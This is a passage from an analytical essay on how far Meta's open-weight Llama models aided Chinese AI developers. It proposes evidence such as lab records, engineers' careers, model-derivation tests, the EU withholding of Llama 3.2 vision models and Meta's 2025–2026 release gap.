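Dated records from inside Chinese laboratories would be the most useful evidence. If a team had tried ChatGLM or BLOOM first and rejected it, or had started work within weeks of the LLaMA leak, the saving would be real and roughly measurable. If most teams began after the summer of 2023, the substitution claim would be nearly right for those teams. CSET's planned study of the PLA's purchases might supply some dates.

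Engineers' careers could show whether know-how spread. If practice on Llama mattered, the same names should appear first on papers about Llama derivatives and later on papers about newly pretrained models. A fair test would compare how soon these engineers' models and those of colleagues who had never worked on Llama reached a given score.

Tests of whether one model was derived from another could reveal undisclosed use of Llama weights. The substitution claim depends on Chinese developers having built their substitutes themselves, and methods such as that of Zhu and colleagues could check this for many models from 2023. Finding undisclosed Llama weights in even one important model would weaken the claim considerably. If the tests found none, developers could still have gained methods and skills from the Llama releases.

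Meta also created a small natural experiment by withholding the image-handling versions of Llama from companies in the European Union, starting with Llama 3.2 in September 2024. Large companies there had good reason to obey the licence. If their image products came out later than those of similar American companies, or were worse, that would support the foundation claim. But Alibaba had released comparable image-handling Qwen models a few weeks earlier, so any delay may have been very short.

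Meta released few open-weight models between Llama 4 in April 2025 and Muse Glimmer in August 2026, the longest interruption in its releases. Chinese developers kept improving their models, and by July 2026 Moonshot was claiming to have caught up with the best closed models. If new weights from Meta had been essential, the Chinese developers' progress should have slowed. Their continued progress is good evidence that they no longer needed Meta's help by 2025, but OpenAI had released open weights in the meantime, and some of the Chinese companies may have been distilling closed models. It can't show how they would have fared without the first LLaMA in 2023, when most of them were just starting.
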